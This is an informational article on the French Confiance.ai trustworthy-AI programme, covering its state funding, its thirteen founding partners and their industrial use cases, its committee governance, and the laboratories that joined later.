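# Confiance.ai: its founding partners, later members and governance

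## The state programme behind Confiance.ai and its money

Confiance.ai was a French research programme that ran from January 2021 to 2024. Its members built methods and software tools for using artificial intelligence in products and services whose failure can hurt people or damage property. The name comes from the French word for trust. Nine industrial groups, two public research bodies and two technological research institutes founded the programme. It had a budget of €45 million, much of it from the French state, which wanted AI that manufacturers could rely on and, where the law requires it, certify.

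The programme's documents repeatedly refer to "critical" systems. The press release for the public launch, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), applies the term to products and services whose accidents, breakdowns or errors could have serious consequences for people and property. Julien Chiaroni, who directed the state scheme to which the programme belonged, used the self-driving car as his example. In *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle* (2021), he wrote that a wrong decision by the car's software may cause a serious accident, and that altered inputs have sometimes caused automatic guidance systems to drive against the traffic.

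Chiaroni attributed the difficulty to deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress in AI. Engineers can examine a system's inputs and outputs, but what happens in between is largely opaque, so the designer struggles to guarantee that it will work properly. He also argued that checking the algorithm alone was not enough, because the finished product combines data, algorithms and electronics, and its safety depends on where and how people use it. A programme on trustworthy AI therefore needed carmakers, aircraft companies and specialists in ordinary safety engineering as well as AI researchers.

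### The Grand Défi and its three pillars

Confiance.ai was the technological part of a Grand Défi ("grand challenge"), a type of French state programme that funds breakthrough technology. The Innovation Council (Conseil de l'innovation), which the government set up in July 2018 with six ministers and six outside experts, chooses the subjects. Each subject must involve a hard and little-explored technical problem, matter to society, offer the prospect of a marketable product, and build on existing strengths in French laboratories and companies. The programmes follow the model of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Each challenge has a director with very wide autonomy, who sets the lines of research, decides how to fund them and works with the ministries to remove regulatory obstacles, according to the council's November press pack (Conseil de l'innovation, 2019).

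At its first meeting, on 18 July 2018, the council picked two challenges on AI, one on medical diagnosis and the other on securing, certifying and making reliable the systems that use AI. Confiance.ai came out of the second, which began in 2019. By April the government had recruited Chiaroni to direct it, according to the spring press pack of the Conseil de l'innovation (2019). He had been director of strategy and programmes at List, the digital-technology institute of the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energies commission, where he had built research partnerships with industry, notably on trust in AI. His new post was at the General Secretariat for Investment (SGPI), which manages state innovation funds on the prime minister's behalf.

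Chiaroni's 2021 article explains why the challenge has three pillars. Companies must be able to design AI systems safely, somebody must be able to test them, and there must be standards to certify them against. Confiance.ai dealt with the first pillar, design.

PRISSMA, a research project on self-driving vehicles, was responsible for conformity assessment, the checks that show whether a product meets its requirements. It began on 16 April 2021, according to PRISSMA's *Project life*. The state transport-safety service STRMTG says the project's members set out to develop a prototype platform for assessing AI when the authorities certify an autonomous vehicle and approve it for a given use. The ministry of ecological transition was a partner. In November 2019 the Innovation Council had expected two or even three projects of this sort, in different fields. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence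 artificielle* (2025), a report by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, lists only one such project, PRISSMA, among the actions the challenge financed.

AFNOR, the French standards association, led the work on standards. The state gave it this mandate in May 2021, according to a document from the energy association ATEE (2025). AFNOR was to draw up a national strategy for AI standards, strengthen French influence in negotiations over them, and bring in smaller companies and researchers who would otherwise stay away. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that follows the "harmonised" European standards is presumed to comply with the regulation. Those who help write the standards therefore help decide what the law will require in practice, as the French AI association Hub France IA openly says in *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024).

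SystemX, which assembled and steered Confiance.ai, is a technological research institute (institut de recherche technologique, or IRT) for digital engineering, where companies and public laboratories carry out joint projects. In the year the programme launched, IRT SystemX (2021) reported 100 economic partners, a third of them large groups and the rest small and medium-sized companies, and 36 academic partners. According to the programme's first call for contributions, the *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2020), SystemX could hire a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher to work on a scientific question raised by industry and pay a university laboratory to supervise them.

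### From the 2019 manifesto to the end of the programme

In July 2019, before the programme existed, eight French industrial groups signed a manifesto on AI for industry with the ministry of economy and finance. Valeo's *AI for Humanity* names them as Air Liquide, Dassault Aviation, EDF, Renault, Safran, Thales, Total and Valeo. The groups agreed to complete a joint review by September, share the findings with policymakers and have a coordinated plan by the end of the year. Their common interests included trust, explainability "and even certifiability", embedded systems, and the use of AI in critical systems generally.

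The launch release presents Confiance.ai as a continuation of this manifesto. That is fair for the companies, but the Innovation Council had chosen the state's challenge a year earlier. The release also includes Airbus among six manifesto groups taking part in the programme, although Airbus was not one of the original eight signatories. It does appear among the sixteen groups that the Cour des comptes lists for the manifesto as it later stood. Five of the original eight became founding partners: Air Liquide, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo.

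In November 2019 the Innovation Council expected the technology project to start in the first quarter of 2020, but work did not begin until January 2021. In between, the future partners spent nine months preparing a common roadmap. The launch release gives no dates for those months, but if they immediately preceded the start of work, they began around April 2020.

The roadmap had five axes, and the call of December 2020 divides the development work along nearly the same lines:

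- Characterising AI. This meant measuring how robust and how explainable an AI component is, and detecting in operation when it meets data unlike those it learned from.
- Trustworthy AI "by design", or methods of building a component so that certain guarantees hold from the start.
- Data and knowledge engineering. The partners wanted tools to annotate and enlarge data sets and to check whether they cover the conditions in which the product will operate.
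- Systems engineering for products that contain AI. The nearest project in the call covers integration, verification, validation and qualification, with certification as the eventual aim.
- Trustworthy embedded AI, for software that has to run inside a vehicle or device within tight limits on size, weight, energy and response time.

Two other projects supported these five. One supplied the common software base and the industrial use cases, and the other adapted existing engineering methods to AI.

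The programme launched publicly on 1 July 2021, half a year after work began, at a Valeo research centre for autonomous vehicles. At the launch, transport minister Jean-Baptiste Djebbari described France's new rules for self-driving vehicles as the first complete framework of their kind in Europe, and said they made safe and certifiable AI more necessary than ever. The programme had project sites at Saclay, south of Paris, and in Toulouse.

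Accounts of when the programme ended differ by a few months. The AI news site ActuIA reports that it concluded in September 2024. The budget covered 2021 to 2024, which would end in December if it meant four full years from January 2021. IRT SystemX writes in *Industrial and responsible AI* only that it led the programme "until 2024". The research may have finished in September and the administrative period later in the year, though none of these accounts draws that distinction. An association that outlived the programme now maintains its results.

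### The €45 million and where it came from

The total is the most certain of the figures. In November 2019, more than a year before work began, the Innovation Council announced a technology project of about €45 million over four years. The launch release of July 2021 gives the same sum for 2021 to 2024 and describes Confiance.ai as the best-funded technological research programme in the national AI strategy until then.

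The state's share is less certain. At the launch, Djebbari put the contribution of the PIA at €30 million. The PIA (programme d'investissements d'avenir, "investments for the future") is a series of state investment programmes. The December 2020 call also gives a figure of €30 million over four years, but as funding for the whole Grand Défi, "supplemented" by contributions from industry and the research bodies. The two statements can both be exactly right only if the other two pillars drew their money from elsewhere.

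Some evidence supports the call's version. In April 2019 the Innovation Council chose two more challenges, on cybersecurity and on the biological production of medicines, and gave each €30 million. A ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale gives a figure of €120 million a year for about four challenges, or about €30 million each. So €30 million looks like the normal allocation for an entire Grand Défi. The other pillars also cost money. The council had estimated the autonomous mobility project at about €10 million over three years, without stating the public share, and ActuIA reported that the state committed €1.2 million to the standards work. If a single sum of €30 million had to cover everything, Confiance.ai can have received at most €28.8 million, less whatever went to PRISSMA.

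The other figure comes from a minister's statement about this particular programme, made after the work had started. Neither document explains the other's figure, and the Cour des comptes gives no separate amount for Confiance.ai in its account of the challenge. It is safest to say that the programme had €45 million, of which the government attributed €30 million to the PIA.

The remaining €15 million is calculated by subtraction and is not a published figure. It presumably came from industry and the research bodies, but neither the call nor the launch release divides it among the partners or specifies whether they provided cash or staff time. The call capped spending on academic contributions at 20 per cent of the programme's budget, or €9 million if the budget was €45 million.

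According to the launch release, the programme mobilised more than 300 full-time equivalents. If that meant 300 people employed throughout the four years, €45 million would come to €37,500 per person per year, too little to cover French engineers and researchers with their overheads. Either the figure is the total number of years worked over the whole programme, which would give a plausible average of €150,000 per year of work, or the partners supplied a lot of labour that the budget does not include.

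The name of the public fund also varies between documents. The Grands Défis originally drew on the Fund for Innovation and Industry, which the government created in January 2018 with €10 billion in state shareholdings and proceeds from share sales. The fund was to yield about €250 million a year, including €120 million for the Grands Défis. The Cour des comptes still names it as the source for this challenge, and PRISSMA's *Funding* does the same for the project on autonomous mobility. The launch release names the PIA instead, Hub France IA adds the recovery plan France Relance, and ActuIA credits France 2030.

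President Macron announced France 2030 in October 2021, three months after Confiance.ai was launched, so it cannot have been the programme's original label. According to the French government's 2026 budget documents, the fourth PIA has since become part of France 2030, which probably explains why later texts use the newer name. The line headed "Grands défis" in those documents covers capital for funds that invest in technology companies and is unrelated to the Innovation Council's challenge on trustworthy AI.

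The Cour des comptes found that the administrations in charge had not kept a complete and rigorous account of the first phase of the AI strategy, which ran from 2018 to 2022. The state had planned €390 million for the budget line that combined the Grands Défis with a smaller scheme called Challenges IA, but committed about €114 million. The auditors could not establish a reliable figure for private contributions to the first phase. They also observed that the two AI challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that the tracking of money and results became patchy as a consequence.

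## The thirteen founding partners

At the public launch on 1 July 2021, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* listed thirteen partners. Nine were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were the CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. Here, "founding partner" means an organisation on that list.

The word "founding" came into use later. The programme's next release, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021), refers to "core" and "structuring" partners. ActuIA wrote of thirteen "founders" in October 2022, and IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) uses "founding members". The thirteen names stayed the same, so the July 2021 list reliably identifies the founding partners.

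### Nine companies with different reasons to join

Valeo, which supplies parts to carmakers, had an obvious commercial interest. When it signed the industry manifesto in 2019, it described itself as the leading manufacturer of driving-assistance sensors. It had taken €1 billion in orders for products with AI in 2018 and employed 200 AI experts. Renault, which makes cars, also wanted to use AI in its factories, and the problem it brought to the programme was a factory one.

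Four of the companies work in aerospace or defence. Airbus makes aircraft, Safran makes aircraft engines and equipment, Thales supplies systems for aeronautics, space, defence and security, and Naval Group builds warships and submarines. *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) points out that industries like these already have strict procedures for proving that software is safe, but those procedures were not written for components that learn from data. Safran also had to keep its work secret. Jacques Yelloz of Safran Electronics & Defense told ActuIA that his team had installed the programme's software on one of its own servers so that it could work on internal problems without a public cloud.

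Less has been published about Naval Group's part in the programme. According to IRT SystemX (2025), the company supplied a use case for detecting anomalies in time series (measurements taken over time) and adopted the programme's data-quality metrics in its own engineering method. SecurityInformed (2022) describes a Naval Group algorithm that helps submarine crews sort sonar sounds by how dangerous they are. The article does not connect the algorithm with Confiance.ai, but this use may help explain why the company would care whether a model can be trusted.

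Air Liquide sells gases to industry and hospitals, and some of its AI problems fit the programme's definition of "critical" only loosely. Fabien Mangeant, the company's chief data and AI officer, uses the term more broadly in *Stratégies d'industrialisation de l'IA de confiance pour les applications industrielles critiques* (2025). He distinguishes safety-critical from business-critical uses and includes gas production planning among his examples. The programme's session at SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety, also included business-critical systems, according to SafeAI's *Confiance.ai* (2022).

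Atos and Sopra Steria are IT services companies, which build and run systems for other organisations. Atos worked with the CEA and SystemX on DQM, a software library that measures, for instance, how well a data set represents the conditions in which a product will operate. Sopra Steria's deputy chief technology officer, Yves Nicolas, told ActuIA that the company had already used the programme's work to assess explainability and robustness on several business problems. The company particularly valued being able to reuse the programme's components one at a time.

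### Two public research bodies and two joint institutes

The programme's first call, the *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* of December 2020, lists the CEA, Inria and both IRTs under the heading "academic". The CEA and Inria are public research bodies, but an IRT's members include companies, which help pay for its work. In *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues thank the "industrial and academic members" of IRT Saint Exupéry for money and knowledge. Engineers from Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales contributed to the paper, and all four companies also became founding partners of Confiance.ai.

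Some people were also affiliated with both industrial and academic partners. Fateh Kaakai, a safety engineer at Thales, was seconded to the programme, and SafeAI's *Panel Discussion* lists him under both Thales and SystemX. Eric Jenn appears under Thales in the 2021 white paper and under IRT Saint Exupéry in the SafeAI session of March 2022. The count of nine industrial partners and four academic ones therefore understates industry's involvement in the programme.

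The CEA took part through its institute List. François Terrier had led the List department that built open tool chains for trustworthy software, covering every stage from the first requirements to integration in the finished equipment. In 2019 he took charge of building the CEA's programme on trustworthy AI. List supplied Pixano, a tool for checking the quality and completeness of training data. Its researchers worked with Valeo on active learning, in which the algorithm picks out the examples most worth labelling by hand. List and Valeo already knew each other well, as CEA-List's *validating theoretical concepts on real world use cases* mentions a joint laboratory with Valeo.

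Inria is the national research institute for digital science and technology. It contributed to TADkit, an open-source toolbox that lets engineers compare and combine more than ten methods of detecting anomalies in time series. SystemX developed the toolbox with Inria, the CEA, IRT Saint Exupéry, Thales and Air Liquide.

IRT Saint Exupéry brought earlier work on certifying machine learning. It hosted DEEL, an international research programme on dependable and explainable learning, which produced the 2021 white paper. DEEL and the Toulouse AI institute ANITI also developed software for explaining a neural network's decisions, and Confiance.ai then tried this software on Renault's welds.

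SystemX wrote much of the programme's software. Its tool DebiAI helps engineers look for bias in a data set and find the conditions in which a model performs badly. The partners tested it on use cases from Thales and Safran, among others.

### What a company had to share

Member companies had to share a real problem with the other partners, some of them from the same industry. *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022) lists four conditions for a use case. A product feature had to use AI, and an authority had to have raised doubts about accepting it. The company had to give access to the data or knowledge behind the feature. The person responsible for the feature also had to help judge the programme's methods, because only that person knew which arguments would convince the authority.

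The company was also supposed to disclose its source code and explain how it had developed and validated the feature. That was a lot to ask, since even the choice of network might be a competitive advantage. A company could substitute public data or a well-known network, but these rarely come with a full development history. The partners could test a tool on them but learn much less about whether the engineering process was sound.

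When a use case was too confidential to share, a partner could try the programme's tools on it internally and report back. Braunschweig and colleagues argue that such cases might be almost more useful than the shared ones, because they would test the methods on problems they were not designed for. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check the results.

AI bought from suppliers was also a problem, because carmakers use other manufacturers' smart cameras without being able to see the code, the training data or the development method. For such systems, the authors expected the programme to produce mainly good questions to ask suppliers.

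The October 2021 release lists the first six use cases without saying who supplied them. Braunschweig and colleagues name the supplier for five.

| First use case | Supplier | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding scenes from a camera | Valeo | Interpret what is on the road |
| Weld inspection | Renault | Judge the quality of a weld from a picture |
| Interpretation of aerial photos | Airbus | Classify what the pictures show |
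| Visual inspection in industry | Safran | Detect "indications", visible signs of a possible defect |
| Collision avoidance for drones | Airbus | Stand in for the look-up table of ACAS Xu, an avoidance system |
| Demand for liquid air | Air Liquide (inferred) | Forecast what customers will need |

The evidence for the last row is indirect but fairly strong. At the programme's SafeAI session, Marc Nabhan of Air Liquide spoke about forecasting customer demand. Braunschweig and colleagues also mention time series among the first use cases, but none of the five they attribute to a partner is a forecasting problem.

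The partners deliberately began with modest problems: neural networks in applications of low criticality, for example where a human stayed in the loop. Many of the features were still prototypes. The set grew to eleven initial use cases by ActuIA's count in October 2022, and Mangeant gives thirteen for the whole programme. The match with the number of founders is a coincidence, since Airbus alone supplied two of the first six use cases.

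### Welds, gas bottles and aerial images

Renault's use case was a camera system that used a neural network to judge welds on the chassis, where a bad weld can make the car unsafe. Renault chose neural networks partly because people who are not software experts can train them. The system classified welds very well in tests, but the factory's quality managers did not trust it.

To try to persuade them, the partners degraded the pictures with blur, dead pixels and changes of brightness, and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. They also used explanation software to highlight the parts of each picture that had influenced the decision. A decision based on the weld rather than the background was a reason to trust the classifier. The paper acknowledges that the tests had limits, because only Renault could say what kinds and levels of disturbance were realistic in its factory.

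By March 2024, Renault's weld inspection had become the first use case on which the partners had tried their evaluation method from end to end, according to IRT SystemX. In February 2025, SystemX announced a public competition on the same problem, with a first prize of €4,000, in *Kick-off of the Welding Quality Detection Challenge Confiance.ai*. According to the competition's page, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a human operator still carried out the inspection for legal reasons. Renault had, however, gained tools for handling its industrial data and better evidence about its system.

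Air Liquide uses cameras to count gas bottles stored outdoors. Most of the training pictures showed sunny days, so the system made more mistakes at night and in rain or snow. SystemX wrote NeuralDE, a library that removes raindrops and snowflakes from each picture and makes night scenes look like day. The pictures are processed before they reach the counting model, so the model did not need retraining.

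IRT SystemX reports that NeuralDE halved the counting error at night and that Air Liquide has put it into production. The March 2024 release gives "precision rates higher than 98%", while the 2025 brochure gives the same figure as accuracy. In machine learning these are different measures. Precision is the share of detected bottles that really are bottles, so it doesn't reflect bottles the system missed, which matter in a stock count. The French word *précision* often just means accuracy, so the difference may come from translation. If the figure does mean accuracy and refers to the same night-time test, the error fell from below 4 per cent to below 2 per cent. The system was then already quite good, and the error fell by less than 2 percentage points. Neither document gives the number of pictures tested.

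Thales used the programme's method on software that detects objects of interest in aerial images. The company checked the algorithm, added synthetic images to the training data, and evaluated and monitored performance with the programme's trust scores. The release gives no figures and calls these "initial steps" towards industrial use. Airbus's early use case also involved aerial images, but the task was classification, and nothing indicates that the two companies worked on the same case.

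Thales's larger contribution was to the engineering method. Its white paper, *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, reproduces a W-shaped diagram from the programme. In the first half of the W, engineers specify the task, prepare the data, and train and verify the model on their own computers. In the second half, they put the model on the hardware that will go into the vehicle or aircraft. They then repeat the tests and add new ones for speed, memory and power consumption, because the model may behave differently on a small embedded processor.

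### EDF, the partner that dropped off the list

The December 2020 call names ten industrial partners, the nine on the July 2021 list plus EDF, the French electricity group. All thirteen names on the July 2021 list also appear in the call, so EDF was the only partner no longer listed after the seven months around the start of work. Neither document gives a reason, and no public explanation has been found.

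EDF was still interested in trusted AI. Some time after the manifesto of July 2019, EDF, Thales and Total opened a joint laboratory at Saclay to develop it for critical systems, with explainability as one of three main topics. EDF may have felt that the laboratory covered its needs, although Thales belonged to it too and still joined Confiance.ai. EDF also kept working with SystemX. In September 2021, two months after the launch, IRT SystemX (2021) named EDF as a partner in a new four-year project on AI for monitoring and managing knowledge. In 2022, EDF and Inria added AI to their existing partnership, as ActuIA reported.

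EDF was a prospective partner in December 2020 but not a founding partner. If it withdrew, it did so only from this programme. The reason may have been money, staff or terms of membership, but there is no evidence to choose between them.

### Airbus and the manifesto

Before the launch, *Methods and tools for trusted AI* (Mattioli and Gelin, 2021) described members of the AI manifesto as companies strongly involved in the programme. According to the launch release, six of the eight manifesto signatories were partners, but one of the six it named, Airbus, was not an original signatory.

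Airbus was not in the next group to sign either. The announcement of the Saclay laboratory lists fourteen signatories: the original eight plus Schlumberger, ST, Orange, Naval Group, Michelin and Saint-Gobain. Airbus is on the later list of sixteen, so it must have signed after these fourteen, though the date is unclear. The release may be right that Airbus had signed by July 2021, but it omits Naval Group, which had signed earlier. If both are counted, at least seven of the nine founding companies signed the manifesto at some point.

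EDF's departure may explain the mistake. Six of the original eight, including EDF, were partners in the December 2020 call. The launch release may have kept that total after EDF left and named Airbus in its place, though this is a guess.

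## How SystemX and the committees ran the programme

The French state sponsored Confiance.ai and paid for much of it. SystemX set up and led the programme, committees of people from the partners made at least some of the main decisions, and seven project teams did the research and wrote the software. Plenty of information about SystemX and the projects is public, but little is public about the committees beyond the names of three chairs and one member, and the outline of one decision from 2022.

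### The state as sponsor

The state acted mainly through Julien Chiaroni. As director of the Grand Défi he had wide autonomy, so he presumably had a lot of influence over the programme before it had committees. He remained visible afterwards, and a CEA-List agenda for a programme day on 6 October lists him as giving the introduction with the programme's scientific coordinator.

More senior officials appeared at public events. Bruno Bonnell, who ran France 2030, was due to speak by video at the opening of the October 2022 conference, according to CEA-List. When the partners presented their method in March 2024, Bonnell described the programme as a state investment meant to turn good research into industrial leadership. Guillaume Avrin, the coordinator of the national AI strategy, said it would help companies prepare for the AI Act.

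None of this shows that a state official sat on the programme's committees. Chiaroni may have attended the steering committee's meetings, and the state may have been able to block its decisions, but no available document confirms either.

### What SystemX was responsible for

The launch release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »*, gives SystemX's mandate as "montage" (setting the programme up) and "pilotage" (steering it once it was running). The release doesn't specify who gave SystemX the job, though it was probably the Grand Défi. SystemX was created under the PIA, the investment programme that also funded Confiance.ai. SystemX started work in early 2013 and had 180 partners over its first ten years, according to IRT SystemX's *SystemX presents its most emblematic results and the outlook through to 2030* (2023).

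SystemX also handled formal business for the group. It hired young researchers and, under the December 2020 call, could also take their university supervisors on secondment. In January 2022 the programme joined EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, and the two agreed to share expertise on AI. EUROCAE (2022) reported that SystemX's director general, Paul Labrogère, signed the agreement. Confiance.ai therefore probably had no legal identity of its own and acted through SystemX, but only the partners' consortium agreement could confirm this.

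Labrogère had spoken for the programme a month earlier, when twelve start-ups and small companies joined it. He said their arrival followed the roadmap, and compared their joining with an earlier SystemX scheme that brought start-ups together with large companies. Michel Morvan, who ranked above Labrogère, was president of SystemX by October 2022. He was also publication director of the programme's second white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024).

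Bertrand Braunschweig, one of two people with coordinating roles closer to the research, was the scientific coordinator. Laboratories answering the first call sent their proposals to him, and he ran the committee that examined them. He also presented the programme to other researchers, notably in the 2022 paper with Gelin of Renault and Terrier of the CEA.

Loïc Cantat spent fifteen years in industry before he joined SystemX in 2016. In an undated profile, he says he heads its Data Science and AI team and also coordinates "the technical and scientific side" of Confiance.ai. That role sounds close to Braunschweig's, so Cantat may have succeeded him, or they may have divided the work, with Braunschweig dealing with the laboratories and Cantat with the software. The second possibility has some support, since IRT SystemX (2025) lists Cantat as a contact for the data tool DebiAI, and members of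 his former team present both DebiAI and the anomaly-detection toolbox TADkit.

### The steering committee and its neighbours

Documents from 2021, 2022 and 2024 mention the steering committee (comité de pilotage), so it probably lasted for most of the programme. Emmanuelle Escorihuela chaired it in July 2021. The launch release omits her employer, but it was very probably Airbus. An unofficial career profile, me.sh's *Emmanuelle Escorihuela*, describes her as Airbus's AI transformation leader for systems.

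This closely matches *Head of Data Analytics, Space Engineering*, an Airbus interview with a Toulouse manager identified only as Emmanuelle. She too had worked on the A400M's electrical power, then managed specialists in systems architecture and testing, and later ran the AI roadmap for aircraft systems. She said she was proud of the effort to certify AI for safety-critical uses. Neither page mentions Confiance.ai or dates her AI job at Airbus, so a small doubt remains about July 2021.

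By March 2024, Juliette Mattioli, a senior AI expert at Thales, chaired the committee. It is unclear when she became chair. She counted collaboration between industrial staff, scientists, data scientists and engineers among the programme's results. If Escorihuela did work for Airbus, both known chairs came from large aerospace companies. SystemX led the programme, but neither chair was on its staff.

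The programme also had an executive committee, which Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide chaired in March 2024, according to IRT SystemX. No public document describes the committee's powers, but its name suggests that it managed the programme between steering committee meetings.

The December 2021 release on the start-ups, *Confiance.ai dévoile les 12 start-up et PME innovantes lauréates* (2021), uses a third name. It describes Mohammed Sijelmassi, chief technology officer of Sopra Steria, as a member of the "comité de direction", or management committee. This could be a separate body or another name for the steering committee, although the same press office had used "comité de pilotage" in French five months earlier. Most likely, the management committee of 2021 was the "executive committee" of the 2024 English release, which would make two bodies rather than three, but this is a guess based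 on the names.

All four known committee members came from companies, but they are known because they chaired a committee or were quoted in the press, which makes them a poor sample. The CEA, Inria and the two IRTs may well have had seats too.

### Seven projects on two sites

The partners organised the work below the committees into seven projects. The table is based on the descriptions in the *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* of December 2020.

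| Project | Type | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and use cases | Support | Put the other projects' components on a common base and collect industrial problems to test them |
| Process, methods and tools | Support | Revise existing engineering practice to cover certification, bias, attacks and large-scale use |
| Characterisation and qualification | Development | Measure the quality of AI components and supervise them in operation |
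| Design | Development | Find ways to build guarantees into both learned models and models based on expert knowledge |
| Data and knowledge engineering | Development | Formalise requirements and manage data throughout a product's life |
| Integration, verification, validation and qualification | Development | Plan tests and manage risks according to how critical the product is |
| Embedded AI | Development | Make AI run reliably on small devices and meet the rules for each sector |

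Braunschweig and colleagues relate this structure to the four stages of making a machine-learning component: managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Work on methods covered all four stages. The support projects were important because a robustness test or a data tool would be of limited use to Renault or Safran until someone had fitted it into a complete engineering process.

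The partners identified more than 40 technical and scientific challenges and revised the list during the first year. They left text, audio and video for later, and put safety before cybersecurity. The programme planned to deliver a set of integrated components every year, and in October 2021 it promised its partners a first version, with more than 20 components, by the end of December.

The projects did not all keep their original names. Two that EUROCAE mentions in January 2022, on process and methodology and on integration and testing, clearly match the list above. But IRT SystemX names Martin Gonzalez, one of its own staff, as head of a Confiance.ai project on "robustness, uncertainty and monitoring", and no project in the 2020 call has that title. The subject overlaps most with characterisation and qualification, so the partners may have renamed that project or split it. A full list of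 project heads would show whether SystemX staff usually led the projects, but none has been found.

The two project sites were close to major partners. SystemX is based at Saclay, and IRT Saint Exupéry and much of Airbus are in Toulouse. Chiaroni called the programme a "Common House", and a shared workplace had practical advantages for people testing tools on another company's data. The annual event was held in Toulouse in October 2021 and a year later at CentraleSupélec, an engineering school near Saclay.

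The launch figure of more than 300 full-time equivalents has no breakdown by employer or site. By October 2021, the programme had nine doctoral theses and four postdocs, according to *"Confiance.ai" programme*.

### How the programme chose four social science projects

In April 2022 the programme invited laboratories in the humanities and social sciences to study how designers, users and customers come to accept trustworthy AI. According to ActuIA, eleven teams sent proposals. A selection committee of programme representatives and two outsiders evaluated the proposals, held seven hearings and recommended four teams. The steering committee accepted all four.

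The programme fully funded the winners' work. Most winners were to start in September and report in early 2023. The industrial partners had influence because they had people on the programme's committees and supplied the use cases that the winners would study.

The two earlier calls followed a similar process. For the December 2020 call to laboratories, partner representatives were to judge the team, the scientific interest and relevance of the proposal, and the budget. "The programme" would then choose on their advice. For the start-ups, a committee of partner representatives reduced 44 candidates to twelve, considering the quality of the offer, the resources involved and the practical constraints. Neither call's announcement mentions outside members or identifies who made the final decision.

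The 2022 case suggests that the steering committee had the final say, but it doesn't show how closely the committee examined the proposals. A committee that accepts every recommendation may have reviewed them carefully and agreed, or may simply have approved a choice that others had made.

### Votes, ownership and each partner's share

No public source gives the committees' full membership or voting rules. There is no evidence on whether each of the thirteen founding partners had a seat or whether votes were weighted by contribution. The abstract of the 2024 white paper summarises the research, from the first survey of existing tools to the final method, but does not cover how the partners made decisions.

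Rules on intellectual property are also missing, although they clearly mattered to companies that worried about sharing their data and source code. Access to the results can be traced. The plan at the launch was to give industrial members usable results as soon as they appeared. The first software environment, in late 2021, was for partners. In March 2024 the partners opened the method and its open-source components to other companies and researchers, calling them a "digital common good". This does not establish who owned the software or whether a founding partner could keep an improvement to itself.

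Each partner's contribution is equally hard to measure. No public table of staff or money by partner has been found, and the credits for individual tools can be ambiguous. For the data-quality library DQM, IRT SystemX first credits a collaboration with Atos and the CEA, then attributes the two families of measurements to "the institute's teams". Both statements may be true if SystemX's engineers did most of the work on the measurements, but they don't show how much Atos and the CEA did.

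### No public evaluation of the programme's management

No public evaluator appears to have published an assessment of how Confiance.ai was run. The closest is the Cour des comptes' work on the national AI strategy, which concerns the level above the programme. The auditors found that more than twenty bodies took part directly in steering and carrying out the strategy's first phase, sometimes without clearly defined roles. The national coordinator, whose team was essentially one deputy, moved from the prime minister's digital department to the economy ministry in March 2020. Over time the administrations also stopped tracking the indicators of whether the strategy was working.

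Confiance.ai received little of this scrutiny. In April 2023 the Cour published a thorough evaluation of the strategy's research strand, but it counts the Grands Défis under the economic strand, which had no comparable evaluation. The programme described itself as one of the projects supporting the strategy's second phase, but the auditors' breakdown of second-phase spending on embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI omits it, probably because its money came from the first phase.

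The Cour's criticisms therefore apply to the state's management of the strategy and are not evidence that SystemX or the committees ran Confiance.ai badly. The favourable accounts are also limited as evidence, since they come mostly from SystemX, the partners and the officials who funded them. For example, IRT SystemX quotes Mattioli, who chaired the steering committee at the time, as saying that the programme overcame more scientific and technical challenges than expected.

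## Partners who joined later and groups that continued after 2024

Confiance.ai's associated partners were laboratories, companies and other bodies that joined the thirteen founders for a defined piece of work. Most of them answered one of three open calls for expressions of interest: one for research laboratories in December 2020, one for start-ups and small companies in July 2021, and one for the humanities and social sciences in April 2022.

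### Eleven laboratories and the terms they accepted

The laboratory call opened on 10 December 2020, and applications of at most three pages were due by 25 January 2021. The founders wanted help with training data, the interaction between people and AI, and the engineering of systems that contain AI. They had already listed some open problems, including how to guarantee that a neural network stays robust when people misuse it and how to ensure that a model installed in a vehicle or device still matches the version its engineers developed.

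Laboratories could take part in four ways, according to the *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt*.

| Contribution | Who did the work | What the programme paid |
|---|---|---|
| One-off study, or use of existing research | The laboratory's own staff | All marginal costs or half the full cost, depending on the type of laboratory |
| Bringing research closer to practical use | A postdoc employed by SystemX | The postdoc's salary and all of the supervision time |
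| Early-stage research on an open problem | A doctoral student or postdoc employed by SystemX | The researcher's salary and all of the supervision time |
| Something else | For the laboratory to propose | For the laboratory to propose |

Marginal costs are the extra costs of a project, such as a temporary researcher's salary. Full cost also includes permanent staff and overheads. Under either formula, a laboratory that did a one-off study had to pay part of the real cost itself.

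Most of the selected laboratories took part through a doctoral student or postdoc. The programme had only nine doctoral theses and four postdocs in October 2021, so many laboratories probably contributed one young researcher and a supervisor.

The call limited academic work to 20 per cent of the budget. There is no published figure for how much of this the laboratories received, and it is unclear whether work by the CEA and Inria counted towards the limit.

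In early 2021 the industrial partners were to hold workshops with the selected laboratories to match the proposals to use cases. Research could start from the third quarter. A laboratory could also reply to the call just to receive invitations to information sessions and scientific days, without becoming a partner.

The October 2021 release, *"Confiance.ai" programme*, lists eleven successful laboratories. Three entries came from northern France: CRIL at the Université d'Artois, CRIStAL in Lille, and a joint entry by LAMIH and CRIStAL. Toulouse had two, the computer science laboratory IRIT and the Institut de mathématiques de Toulouse, which the release links to ANITI. LIP6 at Sorbonne Université, U2IS at ENSTA Paris and LITEM at the Institut Mines-Télécom came from the Paris region. The others were LITIS at INSA Rouen, the aerospace research centre ONERA, and the Inria research team KAIROS.

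### Twelve start-ups and small companies

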